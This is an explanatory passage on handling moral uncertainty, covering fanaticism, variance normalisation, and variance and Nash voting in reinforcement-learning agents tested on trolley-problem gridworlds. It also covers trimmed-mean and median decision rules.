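Ross's other reply was that Doug has the wrong credences and should give such a theory a credence of zero or an infinitesimal one, smaller than any positive real number. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be overconfident. On the usual understanding, a credence of zero means that no evidence could change Doug's mind, but we can imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all his intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection, or God announcing that it is true. An infinitesimal credence departs from the standard theory of probability, and it still seems too low for a view that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held, on some readings.

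MacAskill and colleagues' own main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. A person should give some credence, however small, to the existence of an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, so expected-value reasoning seems to imply that she should go to church. They expect the best solution for cases like this to be the best solution for Doug too, though they say that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory one.

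Baker doubts that solutions will carry over so easily. Some decision theorists let an agent ignore possibilities that she knows to be false, even if her credence in them is slightly above zero. This may work against Pascal's mugger, because the victim plausibly knows that the mugger is lying, but Doug does not similarly know that absolutism is false. Baker raises a related difficulty for solutions that put a limit on value, since some of the moral theories an agent takes seriously have no such limit. These objections make the reply less reassuring, because a solution that depends on dismissing far-fetched factual claims may not help with moral theories that thoughtful people accept. They do not refute the reply, which concerns whatever solution turns out to be best.

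#### Treating absolutism as a ranking

MacAskill and colleagues add two replies specific to moral uncertainty. The first is that absolutism may only rank options, in which case lying is worse than letting people die, but not by any particular amount. For such theories they use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. They then give these scores the same variance as the other theories' values.

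Doug has two options, so lying scores −1 according to absolutism and, after normalisation, +1 according to utilitarianism. The weighted total for lying is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so he should lie. But he would get the same total if the lie only spared someone a headache. With 51 per cent credence in absolutism, he would have to tell the truth even if ten million people would die as a result.

#### Dividing credence between two alignments

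The second reply is that, even if absolutism treats lying as infinitely more important than saving lives, there is more than one way to compare its values with those of utilitarianism. We assumed that saving a life is worth the same on both theories, which makes lying infinitely worse according to absolutism than according to utilitarianism. We could instead assume that lying is equally bad on both, which makes saving a life infinitely less important according to absolutism.

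MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug divide his credence between these alignments. They write each value as a pair of numbers, in which any difference in the first number outweighs any difference in the second, however large. With the costs given above, the values are as follows.

| | Utilitarianism, aligned on saving lives | Utilitarianism, aligned on lying | Absolutism |
|---|---|---|---|
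| Lie | (0, 9.99) | (999, 0) | (−1, 10) |
| Don't lie | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The 999 comes from setting the badness of the lie at 1, which makes saving ten people worth 1,000. Doug should lie if 999 times his credence in the middle column is greater than his credence in absolutism. With 1 per cent credence in absolutism, he needs only about 0.001 per cent in the middle column. The book's table has 99 instead of 999, and so a threshold of one 99th, because the lie's badness there is 0.1, not the 0.01 given in the description of the case.

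Doug gets the intuitive answer, but for a strange reason. The first number in each pair determines his choice, so his credence in the left-hand column, which may be almost 99 per cent, makes no difference. He lies if his credence in the middle column is 0.002 per cent, but lets ten people die if it is 0.0005 per cent. A theory with very low credence still determines the decision, although it now happens to favour the option most people prefer. MacAskill and colleagues find the alignment on saving lives more plausible. They also accept, in response to Tarsney, that these pairs may not fit their own account of the universal scale.

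### Choices between two options

In any choice between two options, such as Doug's headache case, narrow normalisation gives every theory that is not indifferent the same gap between the options. The option with more credence behind it therefore wins, whatever the stakes.

Kate would therefore keep her money, because 80 per cent of her credence is in common-sense views. Under MEC, she would donate if the gap between donating and keeping the money were more than four times as large on Singer's view as on common-sense views.

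The drawback of normalisation is clearest when two theories plainly share a scale. Suppose Susan, the doctor with one vial of a drug, can now only give it all to Anne, a human, or split it between Anne and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If chimpanzees do not count, giving it all to Anne is better by 50 to 49. If they count as much as humans, splitting it is better by 98 to 50. Under MEC, she should split the drug if her credence that chimpanzees count is above 1/49, or about 2 per cent. Under narrow variance voting, the threshold is 50 per cent, so at 49 per cent she should let Charlotte die to gain one point of welfare for Anne.

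### Singer and Dudeism

Baker argues that normalisation makes a decision rule insensitive to stakes. In Baker's example, an agent has equal credence in Singer's demanding ethics and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put much more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking white Russians. But normalisation gives the two theories equal weight. If she must choose between an evening of charity work and one of bowling, narrow variance voting produces a tie, and a slight rise in her credence in Dudeism makes the rule favour bowling.

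Baker also gives an abstract version for readers who do not share the intuition. An agent has credence one half that it is extremely important to do one thing, and credence one half that she should do another, but only in a very weak sense of "should". It seems clear that she should do the first.

Defenders of variance voting can repeat the reply to Sepielli, that incomparable theories have no shared stakes for the agent to respect. Saying that more is at stake according to Singer than according to Dudeism already compares the two theories, and if that comparison is sound, MacAskill and colleagues would not normalise them. Baker acknowledges that they proposed normalisation for incomparable theories, but points out that they return to it when they discuss fanaticism. That later passage concerns Doug's two alignments, which match the theories on a particular act and do not equalise their variances.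 So the objection does not apply to the book's proposal. It does succeed against anyone who would normalise all theories by default, an idea Baker says is common enough to deserve an answer.

The reply is convincing when there is no basis for comparison. It doesn't justify normalisation in Susan's case, where the two views agree about the value of human welfare. The case of Singer and Dudeism falls somewhere in between. If an evening's relaxation is worth about the same to the agent on both views, they differ mainly over whether strangers' lives matter too, and Singer's view has much higher stakes. A committed Dudeist might say that taking it easy is as important as Singer thinks saving lives is. But that would be an amplified Dudeism, which seems to deserve less credence than the ordinary kind.

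Broad normalisation, which uses all conceivable options, would let some choices matter more than others under the same theory, but it may still give Baker the wrong answer. If only relaxation matters under Dudeism, then relaxation accounts for all of the theory's variance. Rescaling could then make the difference between a restful evening and a tiring one large even by the standards of Singer's theory.

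The appeal to incomparability also does not help with cases like the three offers, where a series of choices turns out worse on every theory. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation shares this problem with several other approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. One of them is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence. Gustafsson had earlier defended that rule with Torpman.

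Normalising comparable theories prevents fanaticism by ignoring real differences in their stakes. When theories are not comparable, there are no such differences to ignore, and the fanaticism that normalising prevents comes from an arbitrary choice of units. Baker concludes that it is difficult to see how any form of MEC could respond to stakes and still avoid fanatical results.

### Comparing views about the long-term future

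Variance normalisation has had at least one prominent use since then. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare it with other methods when asking how good the future would have to be to count as mostly great. They consider an agent who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. Value has no limits on the first view, both an upper and a lower limit on the second, and only an upper limit on the third.

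| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Both limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

This table fixes extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that method implausible, because it depends on how much of the universe people can affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to discover that this region is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. The discovery made the best feasible future vastly better according to the unlimited view. Someone who kept that future's value fixed at 1 would have had to cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been for all options of a known size. Variance normalisation over a fixed prior distribution of outcomes avoids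 this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible.

They also try comparing the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad bad things are, and the two views with an upper limit seem to agree about how good good things are. Linking these comparisons puts all three views on one scale, on which the unlimited view generally has the highest stakes.

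The methods disagree about a choice between two policies.

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused policy | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused policy | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we use the values in the first table and take dystopia to be the worst feasible future, the safety-focused policy is worth about 0.53 and the upside-focused policy about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Under variance normalisation, Forethought finds the safety-focused policy only slightly more attractive. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused policy is much better.

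Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which method is right. But they apply variance normalisation to views that they also think we can compare directly, whereas MacAskill's book with Bykvist and Ord reserves it for theories that cannot be compared. By the book's standard, if the pairwise comparisons are sound, the pairwise method should take priority and the agent should prefer the upside-focused policy, despite its 20 per cent risk of extinction and 10 per cent risk of dystopia.

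## Applying variance voting to a learning agent

An agent acting in the world usually makes many small choices in a row and may have to learn from experience what each one leads to. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) were the first to build variance voting into such an agent. Their work shows which parts of the method carry over from single choices and which need a new definition.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trial runs, or episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to maximise its total reward. Many agents do this by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness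 function, Wᵢ, for each moral theory. Each theory then has its own Q-values, where Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total choiceworthiness, according to theory i, from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

### Variance over what?

The agent needs a set of options over which to rescale the theories. It could rescale separately in every state, using only the actions available there. This is narrow normalisation, and it would make the agent insensitive to stakes whenever it had only two actions. It could instead treat each complete policy as an option, but there are far too many policies to list. With only 20 states and four actions in each, there are about a trillion.

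Ecoffet and Lehman's solution lies between the two. For each theory, the agent calculates the variance of the Q-values across the actions in each state. It then averages these variances over the states it encounters while following its policy. If there are k actions in each state and μᵢ(s) is theory i's mean Q-value in state s, the averaged variance is

σᵢ² = average over states s of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

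In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. The constant ε, which is one in a million in the experiments, prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions in all states.

The mean varies from state to state while the divisor stays the same, so a theory has a lot of influence in states where the actions differ greatly by its own standard and little where they hardly differ. The broad normalisation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour also averages the variance within each choice over many choices, but it weights the choices by the agent's fundamental prior, which is very hard to find out. Ecoffet and Lehman instead weight them by how often the agent faces them, which a program can measure.

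Like broad normalisation, a fixed divisor stops the agent from accepting all three offers in the earlier example, which together would leave it worse off on every theory.

### Learning the values

In Q-learning, the best-known method for learning Q-values, the program calculates each value as if it will take the highest-valued action in every later state. This is reasonable with one reward, but with several theories, the program calculates each theory's Q-values as if that theory will control all later choices. Ecoffet and Lehman call this error the illusion of control, a term from earlier work on systems with several learners.

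They demonstrate it with a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In this version, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first it has to lie to a guard protecting him. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism. Under deontology, the lie is bad and pushing the man is much worse. Lying and then not pushing him is pointless under both theories.

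A numerical example shows the error. Suppose that, after rescaling and weighting by credence, pushing the man has a value of 3 under utilitarianism, while under deontology the lie has a value of −1 and the push a further −4. Q-learning gives lying a utilitarian value of 3 because it assumes that the push will follow. This outweighs the deontological −1, so the agent lies. At the next step, the deontological −4 outweighs the utilitarian 3, so the agent does not push, and its lie has saved nobody.

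Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this with an algorithm they call Variance-SARSA. SARSA is an established learning method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it picks its next action, a′, and moves its estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) towards the target

yᵢ = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢ × Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The discount factor γᵢ sets the weight given to later choiceworthiness, and it is 1 in all the experiments. The update uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning would use the best next action according to theory i. In our example, the agent will not push the man, so the utilitarian value of lying is 0 under this update and the agent does not lie. In the experiments, agents trained with Q-learning often lied without pushing the man. Agents trained with Variance-SARSA rarely did so, and Ecoffet and Lehman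 attribute those cases to small instabilities in training.

During training, the program draws random credences at the start of each episode and feeds them to its neural networks along with the state. One network for each theory estimates the Q-values, and another estimates the averaged variance at those credences. A designer can therefore change the agent's credences without retraining it.

Whether the learning converges depends on the variances. If they stay constant, each theory has a fixed weight, Cᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε). A result by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars then implies that learning each theory's Q-values separately is equivalent to ordinary SARSA with a single reward, the weighted sum of the theories' values. But the variances help determine the agent's policy, and the policy affects the variances by changing which states the agent visits. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments the variances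 converged, although the agent's decisions in the guard problem oscillated slightly around an equilibrium.

They also give an example in which convergence is impossible. The agent has a credence of one half in each of two theories, and its first action determines which of two states it visits next. Theory 1 values the first action at 0 and the second at 100, while Theory 2 reverses these values. In the next state, the theories agree about what to do, but the theory that favoured going there assigns a wider gap in value between the actions. If the agent takes the first action, the averaged variance is 1,252 for Theory 1 and 1,300 for Theory 2. Theory 2 therefore has slightly less weight, so the agent should have taken the second action, which Theory 1 favours. If it switches, the variances are reversed and it should switch back.

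Ecoffet and Lehman suggest an algorithm, Variance-PG, that could settle on taking each action half of the time. They expect it always to converge with perfect training, but they only outline it. The cycle arises because the policy determines how much weight each state gets. If the agent gave the two later states equal, fixed weights, the theories would have the same variance and the first choice would be a tie.

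### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman compare variance voting with Nash voting, in which a separate neural network represents each theory and learns to vote for the best results by that theory's standard. All the networks start each episode with the same budget. At every step, each network casts a vote of any size for or against each action, and the size of each vote is deducted from its budget. The agent weights each network's votes by its credence in the corresponding theory, adds up the weighted votes for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If a network's votes exceed its remaining budget, the program scales them down to fit, and the network cannot vote for the rest of the episode. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.

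Credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets because otherwise splitting a theory into versions could increase its influence. Suppose a vote uses an amount of budget equal to its square, so a budget of 0.4 allows a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63. If budgets were proportional to credence, utilitarianism with 60 per cent would have a vote of about 0.77 and would defeat deontology with 40 per cent. But if the designer distinguished two versions of deontology that agree about the present choice, and gave each a credence of 20 per cent, each would have a vote of √0.2, or about 0.45, and their combined vote of 0.89 would defeat utilitarianism. When credences multiply the votes instead, the two versions together have the same influence as the original theory.

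Nash voting encourages tactical voting, in which a network's votes do not reflect how strongly its theory favours each action. A network that expects only one important decision in an episode gains nothing by saving its budget, so it will put all of it behind its favourite action, even if that action is only slightly better than the next. Ecoffet and Lehman call the two resulting flaws Stakes Insensitivity and No Compromise. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that one network could learn to exhaust another's budget by steering the agent into situations with high stakes for the other network's theory.

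Variance voting can be derived from Nash voting by removing the opportunity to vote tactically. Each network's votes must be its theory's Q-values, minus a constant it chooses for each state, divided by a single number it chooses for all states. The cost of the votes is the sum of their squares. Subtracting the mean in each state minimises this cost without changing the result of the vote. To maximise its influence, a network then divides by the smallest number that keeps it within its budget over the whole episode. With equal budgets, that number is proportional to the square root of the averaged variance, which gives the policy formula above.

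This is another argument that equal say requires equal variance. Like the geometric argument, it depends on using squares. An absolute cost would lead to the mean absolute deviation from the median instead. Ecoffet and Lehman used the absolute cost in their main Nash voting experiments because it gave more stable results. The derivation also assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, although votes are meant to influence which states occur.

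### The classic trolley problem

The experiments take place in gridworlds, simple environments in which the agent moves one square at a time. In the classic trolley problem, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch in time to send it onto another track, where it will hit one bystander. X varies from 1 to 10 between episodes. Ecoffet and Lehman's version of utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while their version of deontology counts only the harm the agent causes.

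| | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Under MEC, the choice depends on the arbitrary unit used for deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman confirm this by training agents on two versions of the theory. The "boosted" version values flipping the switch at −10 instead of −1, which changes the scale but not the preferences. This change moved the boundary between flipping the switch and doing nothing a long way under MEC, but had no effect on it under variance voting.

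The trained agent also responded to stakes. As X rose, it flipped the switch at lower credences in utilitarianism. It could do this with only two options because it averaged the variance over episodes with different numbers of people on the track.

We can estimate the effect by treating each episode as a single choice between two actions. The deontological gap is always 1. The utilitarian gap, X − 1, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 9, so its root mean square is about 5.2. The agent therefore divides the utilitarian gap by a number about 5.2 times as large as the one it uses for the deontological gap, whatever X is in the current episode. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent flips the switch.

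| People on the track | MEC | MEC, boosted deontology | Variance within this choice | Variance averaged over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 50% | 37% |

The trained agent's exact thresholds may differ, because it has four possible moves and takes several steps in each episode.

Under Nash voting, the agent followed whichever theory had the higher credence, whatever the value of X. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode without renewing the budgets, and did not reveal the second value of X in advance. The networks could now benefit from saving votes when little was at stake in the first problem, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

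Averaging over episodes restores stakes sensitivity within a theory, but the stakes are relative to what the agent encountered in training. If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian divisor would have been 11 times larger. The agent would then have needed a credence in utilitarianism of about 86 per cent, instead of 37 per cent, to save ten people. The choice and the theories are the same in both cases, so whoever designs the training environment has a great deal of control over how much each theory counts.

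A theory that is rarely relevant can also gain a lot of influence. Suppose the agent always has two actions, and a theory distinguishes between them in only one state in 10,000. Its averaged standard deviation is then a hundredth of what it would be if the same gap occurred in every state. In the one state where the theory matters, its normalised gap is 200 instead of 2, so it outweighs a rival with a gap of 2 at any credence above about 1 per cent. This looks like fanaticism in that state alone, but it may be fair over the agent's whole life, since the theory doesn't influence any other choice.

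### The double trolley problem

In the second problem, the agent can push the large man onto the track, send the trolley towards two bystanders, or do nothing. Pushing the man harms the fewest people but is by far the worst option according to deontology. Switching the trolley is nearly as good as pushing according to utilitarianism and nearly as good as doing nothing according to deontology, so it seems a natural compromise. The table gives Ecoffet and Lehman's values for ten people on the track and the values we get by normalising over this single choice.

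| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total with equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

On these figures, switching wins when the credence in deontology is between about 12 and 77 per cent. Below that range the agent pushes the man, and above it, it does nothing. If we average the variance over all values of X from 1 to 10, the range is about 20 to 86 per cent with ten people on the track, but only about 20 to 43 per cent with three. This fits the experiment, in which the variance-voting agent chose the compromise of switching when its credences were fairly similar, and did so more often as X rose.

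Like variance voting, MEC on the original values can compromise by selecting switching. It does so for credences in deontology between 25 and 89 per cent, although those limits would change with the units.

Nash voting never selected the compromise, apart from minor artefacts of training. The network for the theory with more credence could always outvote the other, so it had no reason to accept its second choice. To find out whether tactical voting was responsible, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against unknown opponents. In each training episode, either network might represent utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology", on which switching was worse than pushing the man. They included the altered theory to make it harder for the networks to predict each other's votes, not as a plausible moral view. When they tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent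 sometimes chose the compromise. Tactical voting therefore seems to explain the original result at least partly, although training was unstable in this experiment.

### The doomsday trolley problem

The third problem is the classic one with an extra action that triggers a "doomsday" event. This action is the worst option on both theories, so the agent should never take it. The values are again for ten people on the track.

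| | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The variance-voting agent never chose doomsday, but the option made it do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have flipped the switch. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In a single-choice calculation, adding doomsday raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 139 for utilitarianism, and from 0.5 to about 4.5 for deontology. The normalised gap between flipping the switch and doing nothing therefore falls from 2 on both theories to 0.065 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology. The agent then flips the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.22/(0.22 + 0.065), or about 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without doomsday. If we average the variance over all values of X, the threshold rises more, from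 about 37 to 78 per cent.

The shift is larger the worse doomsday is. If doomsday's utilitarian value were −30,000 and nothing else changed, the agent would let ten people die unless its credence in utilitarianism was above 99.7 per cent. As with the catastrophe among 101 options, this outlier removes nearly all of utilitarianism's influence over an ordinary choice.

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the agent cannot solve this problem by removing options that are worse than some other option on every theory before it calculates the variances, if it has even a small credence in a third theory that favours doomsday. Suppose that an agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and nearly 40 per cent in deontology, and normalises within the present choice. It removes doomsday and flips the switch. If we move 0.1 per cent of its credence to a theory that favours doomsday and is indifferent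 between the other two actions, the agent has to put doomsday back. It then does nothing, so a theory with almost no credence has changed the agent's choice between two actions that the theory ranks equally.

They also mention counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work. Nash voting did not have the problem in this experiment, presumably because neither network had to use votes on an action that no theory supported. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting satisfies the independence condition in general but violates the Pareto principle, which says that the agent should not choose an action if another is better on every theory. They prove that variance voting satisfies the Pareto principle in each state once learning has converged. Since Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can satisfy both conditions without letting one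 theory determine every result, they doubt that anyone can remove all the flaws at once.

They also consider picking a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and doing what it recommends. This cannot produce a compromise, and it is dangerous in a machine that makes many decisions. If a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours pressing a doomsday button, and the agent picks a theory at every step, it has a 63 per cent chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Picking a theory only once would reduce the risk, but different teams may deploy many such agents, and each update to the credences seems to require another draw.

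### Limits of the experiments and later work

These experiments demonstrate well how the methods behave, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in practice. The gridworlds are tiny, and Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the theories' values by hand. They trained each variant only once, and where the results were unstable, they chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. The credences came from outside the agent, which could not revise them from experience. Later researchers have worked on each of these limits, mostly without variance normalisation.

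#### Values for the theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) objects that Ecoffet and Lehman's approach has difficulty comparing utilitarian theories, which score each action, with deontological theories, which tend only to classify actions as permissible or not. Ecoffet and Lehman's supplement suggests the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. One could also score permissible actions as 1 and forbidden ones as 0. But variance normalisation widens the gap between the two scores when one of them is rare, so a rule that forbids few actions would gain influence merely because the designer had listed more permissible ones.

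Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic doubt about using rewards to represent morality. Moral reasons, such as promises and harms, come in different kinds, whereas rewards are numbers that a program can always add up. Variance voting keeps the theories separate while the agent learns their values, but it still represents everything that matters under each theory as one number, and the agent eventually adds these numbers.

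Some researchers use language models to avoid writing the values by hand. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a method for training language models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-ethical reasoning to unfamiliar scenarios, starting from 680 ambiguous moral cases. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, also combine judgements from different ethical theories. They prompt a language model to evaluate an agent's possible actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. From each perspective, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the actions.

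This in effect gives every perspective an equal budget in every state, which protects strongly against fanaticism. The gap between two actions can never exceed 1. In a credence-weighted average, a perspective with 1 per cent credence could therefore contribute at most 0.01, and would determine the choice only if the others rated the actions almost equally. The drawback is that the budget is the same for trivial and momentous choices.

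Dubey and colleagues use a method for combining readings from several sensors, rather than a simple average. It reduces the weight of any source that conflicts with the rest. That makes sense for sensors, because a reading that differs from all the others probably comes from a faulty instrument. It is harder to justify for moral views, because a perspective that disagrees with the other four gets less influence than its credence would imply, which is contrary to equal say.

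They tested the method on two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, and should comfort crying babies along the way without waking sleeping ones. The robot learned to do this almost perfectly, but a handwritten reward worked even better. In the other, a driver has to rescue trapped grandmothers without hitting other cars. Here the combined judgements balanced the conflicting goals better than the alternatives, including the handwritten reward. So the approach seems most useful when suitable rewards are hard to specify.

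#### Larger environments

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses the survival game Craftax, a much larger environment than Ecoffet and Lehman's, and trains each agent for a billion steps, compared with their ten million. Each agent has a game reward and a single ethical rule, such as a ban on killing harmless creatures, rather than credence divided among several theories. Every violation of the rule carries a fixed penalty of 10.

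Their results still bear on variance voting because, once the variances have settled, Variance-SARSA is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of rewards, one of the four methods that Singh and colleagues compare. The four methods were indistinguishable in average reward and average number of violations, but differed in the worst tenth of episodes. In those episodes, agents trained on a weighted sum committed an average of 2.2 violations, while agents whose training applied a limit of one violation to each episode separately committed 1.04, with the same average reward.

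A weighted sum lets good conduct in one episode compensate for bad conduct in another, and no choice of weights can express a limit that applies to every episode. Variance voting would therefore leave out any such limit that a theory includes, even if the agent has high credence in that theory.

#### Credences that depend on the context

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) question whether an agent should use the same credences in every situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The value of the insulin depends on how long a military blockade will last, which the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably. It therefore multiplies its credence in utilitarianism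 by 0.1 when it evaluates the left room, then rescales the credences to sum to 1. Its credence in utilitarianism is now about 0.13 for the left room and still 0.6 for the right room.

This procedure changes the credences but not the stakes, so MEC remains vulnerable to fanaticism. If a theory's credence falls to a tenth of its earlier value, stakes about ten times as high would give it the same influence as before.

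Szabo and Modgil also prove that MEC can violate the Pareto principle when the credences differ between actions. They illustrate this with act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent normally follows rules and considers consequences directly only when the rules fall short.

| | Credence for the left room | Value of the left room | Credence for the right room | Value of the right room |
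|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The left room is better on both theories, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil think this is not necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

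However, the result depends on the zero point of each scale, and an interval scale has no fixed zero. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, they become 1 and 0, which represent the theory equally well. The expected choiceworthiness is then 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Variance normalisation also sends the robot left, because both theories' values become +1 for the left room and −1 for the right. Subtracting the mean can change the decision only when the credences in the theories vary from one action to another.

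## Trimming extreme evaluations or taking the median

Variance normalisation limits a high-stakes theory's influence by changing its scale. Another approach keeps the scale and ignores evaluations far from the rest, much as some sports drop a competitor's highest and lowest marks. Szabo and colleagues propose two such rules, the highest k-trimmed mean and the highest median, in a paper published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2024.

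They represent each moral theory as a function that gives every option a number, and they assume that all the theories' numbers already lie on one scale. This assumption rules out normalisation, because if a gap of 9,000 according to deontology really is 9,000 times as large as a gap of 1 according to utilitarianism, equalising the variances discards correct information. They therefore study the fanaticism that remains after the agent has settled how the theories' units compare. In that situation, MacAskill and colleagues would use plain MEC.

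Szabo and colleagues want a different method for a political reason. They treat credence as a theory's share of support in a society, and they argue that fanaticism undermines the "democratic" motivation for considering several theories.

### The formal definition

The formal definition of fanaticism builds on the dominant subsets from the removal test. Let T be a set of theories, c their credences and f a decision rule, so that f(T, c) is the ranking of the options that the rule produces. A subset D of the theories is dominant if

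f(D, c) = f(T, c) and f(T \ D, c) ≠ f(T, c)

Here T \ D means all the theories outside D, and the credences in each group are scaled up to sum to 1.

A rule is k-fanatical if, for every set of theories S with total credence 1 − k, there is a set D with total credence k that is dominant in the combined set S ∪ D. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 1, however small.

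Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is Pascalian. Their proof uses the fact that D can contain a single theory whose ranking differs from that of the others and whose values are far enough apart to outweigh them. If this theory has credence k, and the other theories' average values for any two options differ by at most g, then it outweighs them when its own values for each pair of options differ by more than (1 − k)g/k. With g = 10 and a credence of one in a million, the theory needs gaps of just under 10 million, which MEC allows.

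They prove the same of maximin, a cautious rule that chooses the option whose lowest value under any theory is highest. Maximin ignores credence, so if one theory gives every option a lower value than any other theory does, it determines the whole ranking, even if the differences between its values are small. For example, if one theory values option A at −2 and option B at −1, and all the other theories' values lie between 0 and 10, maximin chooses B even if every other theory strongly favours A.

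### The two rules

To find an option's k-trimmed mean, the agent ranks the theories by the value they give that option. She leaves out the theories at the bottom whose combined credence is no more than k, does the same at the top, and takes a credence-weighted average of the rest. She then chooses the option with the highest trimmed mean. With k = 0 the rule is MEC, and k must be below 0.5.

Under the highest-median rule, she scores each option by its median value, the point in its list with half the credence on either side, and chooses the option with the highest score. The trimmed mean approaches this rule as k approaches 0.5.

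Both rules give the intuitive answer for the firefighting robot, which has a credence of 0.01 in deontology. With k = 0.1, the robot leaves out deontology's evaluation of both rooms. The left room then scores −1 and the right room −2, so the robot goes left. The medians are also −1 and −2. Under each rule, the robot goes to the right room if its credence in deontology is above a threshold that we can calculate.

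| Rule | Credence in deontology above which the robot goes right |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% |
| MEC | 0.011% |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.25 | 25% |
| Highest median | 50% |
| Narrow variance voting | 50% |

The trimmed mean changes abruptly at its threshold. When the credence in deontology is 10 per cent, the left room scores −1. At 11 per cent, deontology counts in full, and the scores are −1,100.89 for the left room and −111.78 for the right. If the credences came from a survey of 1,000 people, the 101st supporter of deontology would reverse the robot's decision.

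Szabo and colleagues prove that the k-trimmed mean is not fanatical for groups with total credence up to k, but that it is for larger groups. One example proves the first claim. Suppose that all the other theories value A at 1 and B at 0. Whatever values a group with credence k or less assigns to A, the agent will leave out every value above or below 1, so A still scores 1. B still scores 0 for the same reason, so the group has not changed the ranking. The second claim holds because a single theory with credence above k always stays in the average, where it can outweigh the others as it can under MEC.

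Several theories can also do this together. Suppose the robot has 6 per cent credence in each of two versions of deontology, one with the original values of −10,000 and −1,000 for the two rooms and the other with −9,000 and −900. With k = 0.1, the robot leaves out only the first version, because leaving out both would remove 12 per cent. The second version remains and makes the robot go right.

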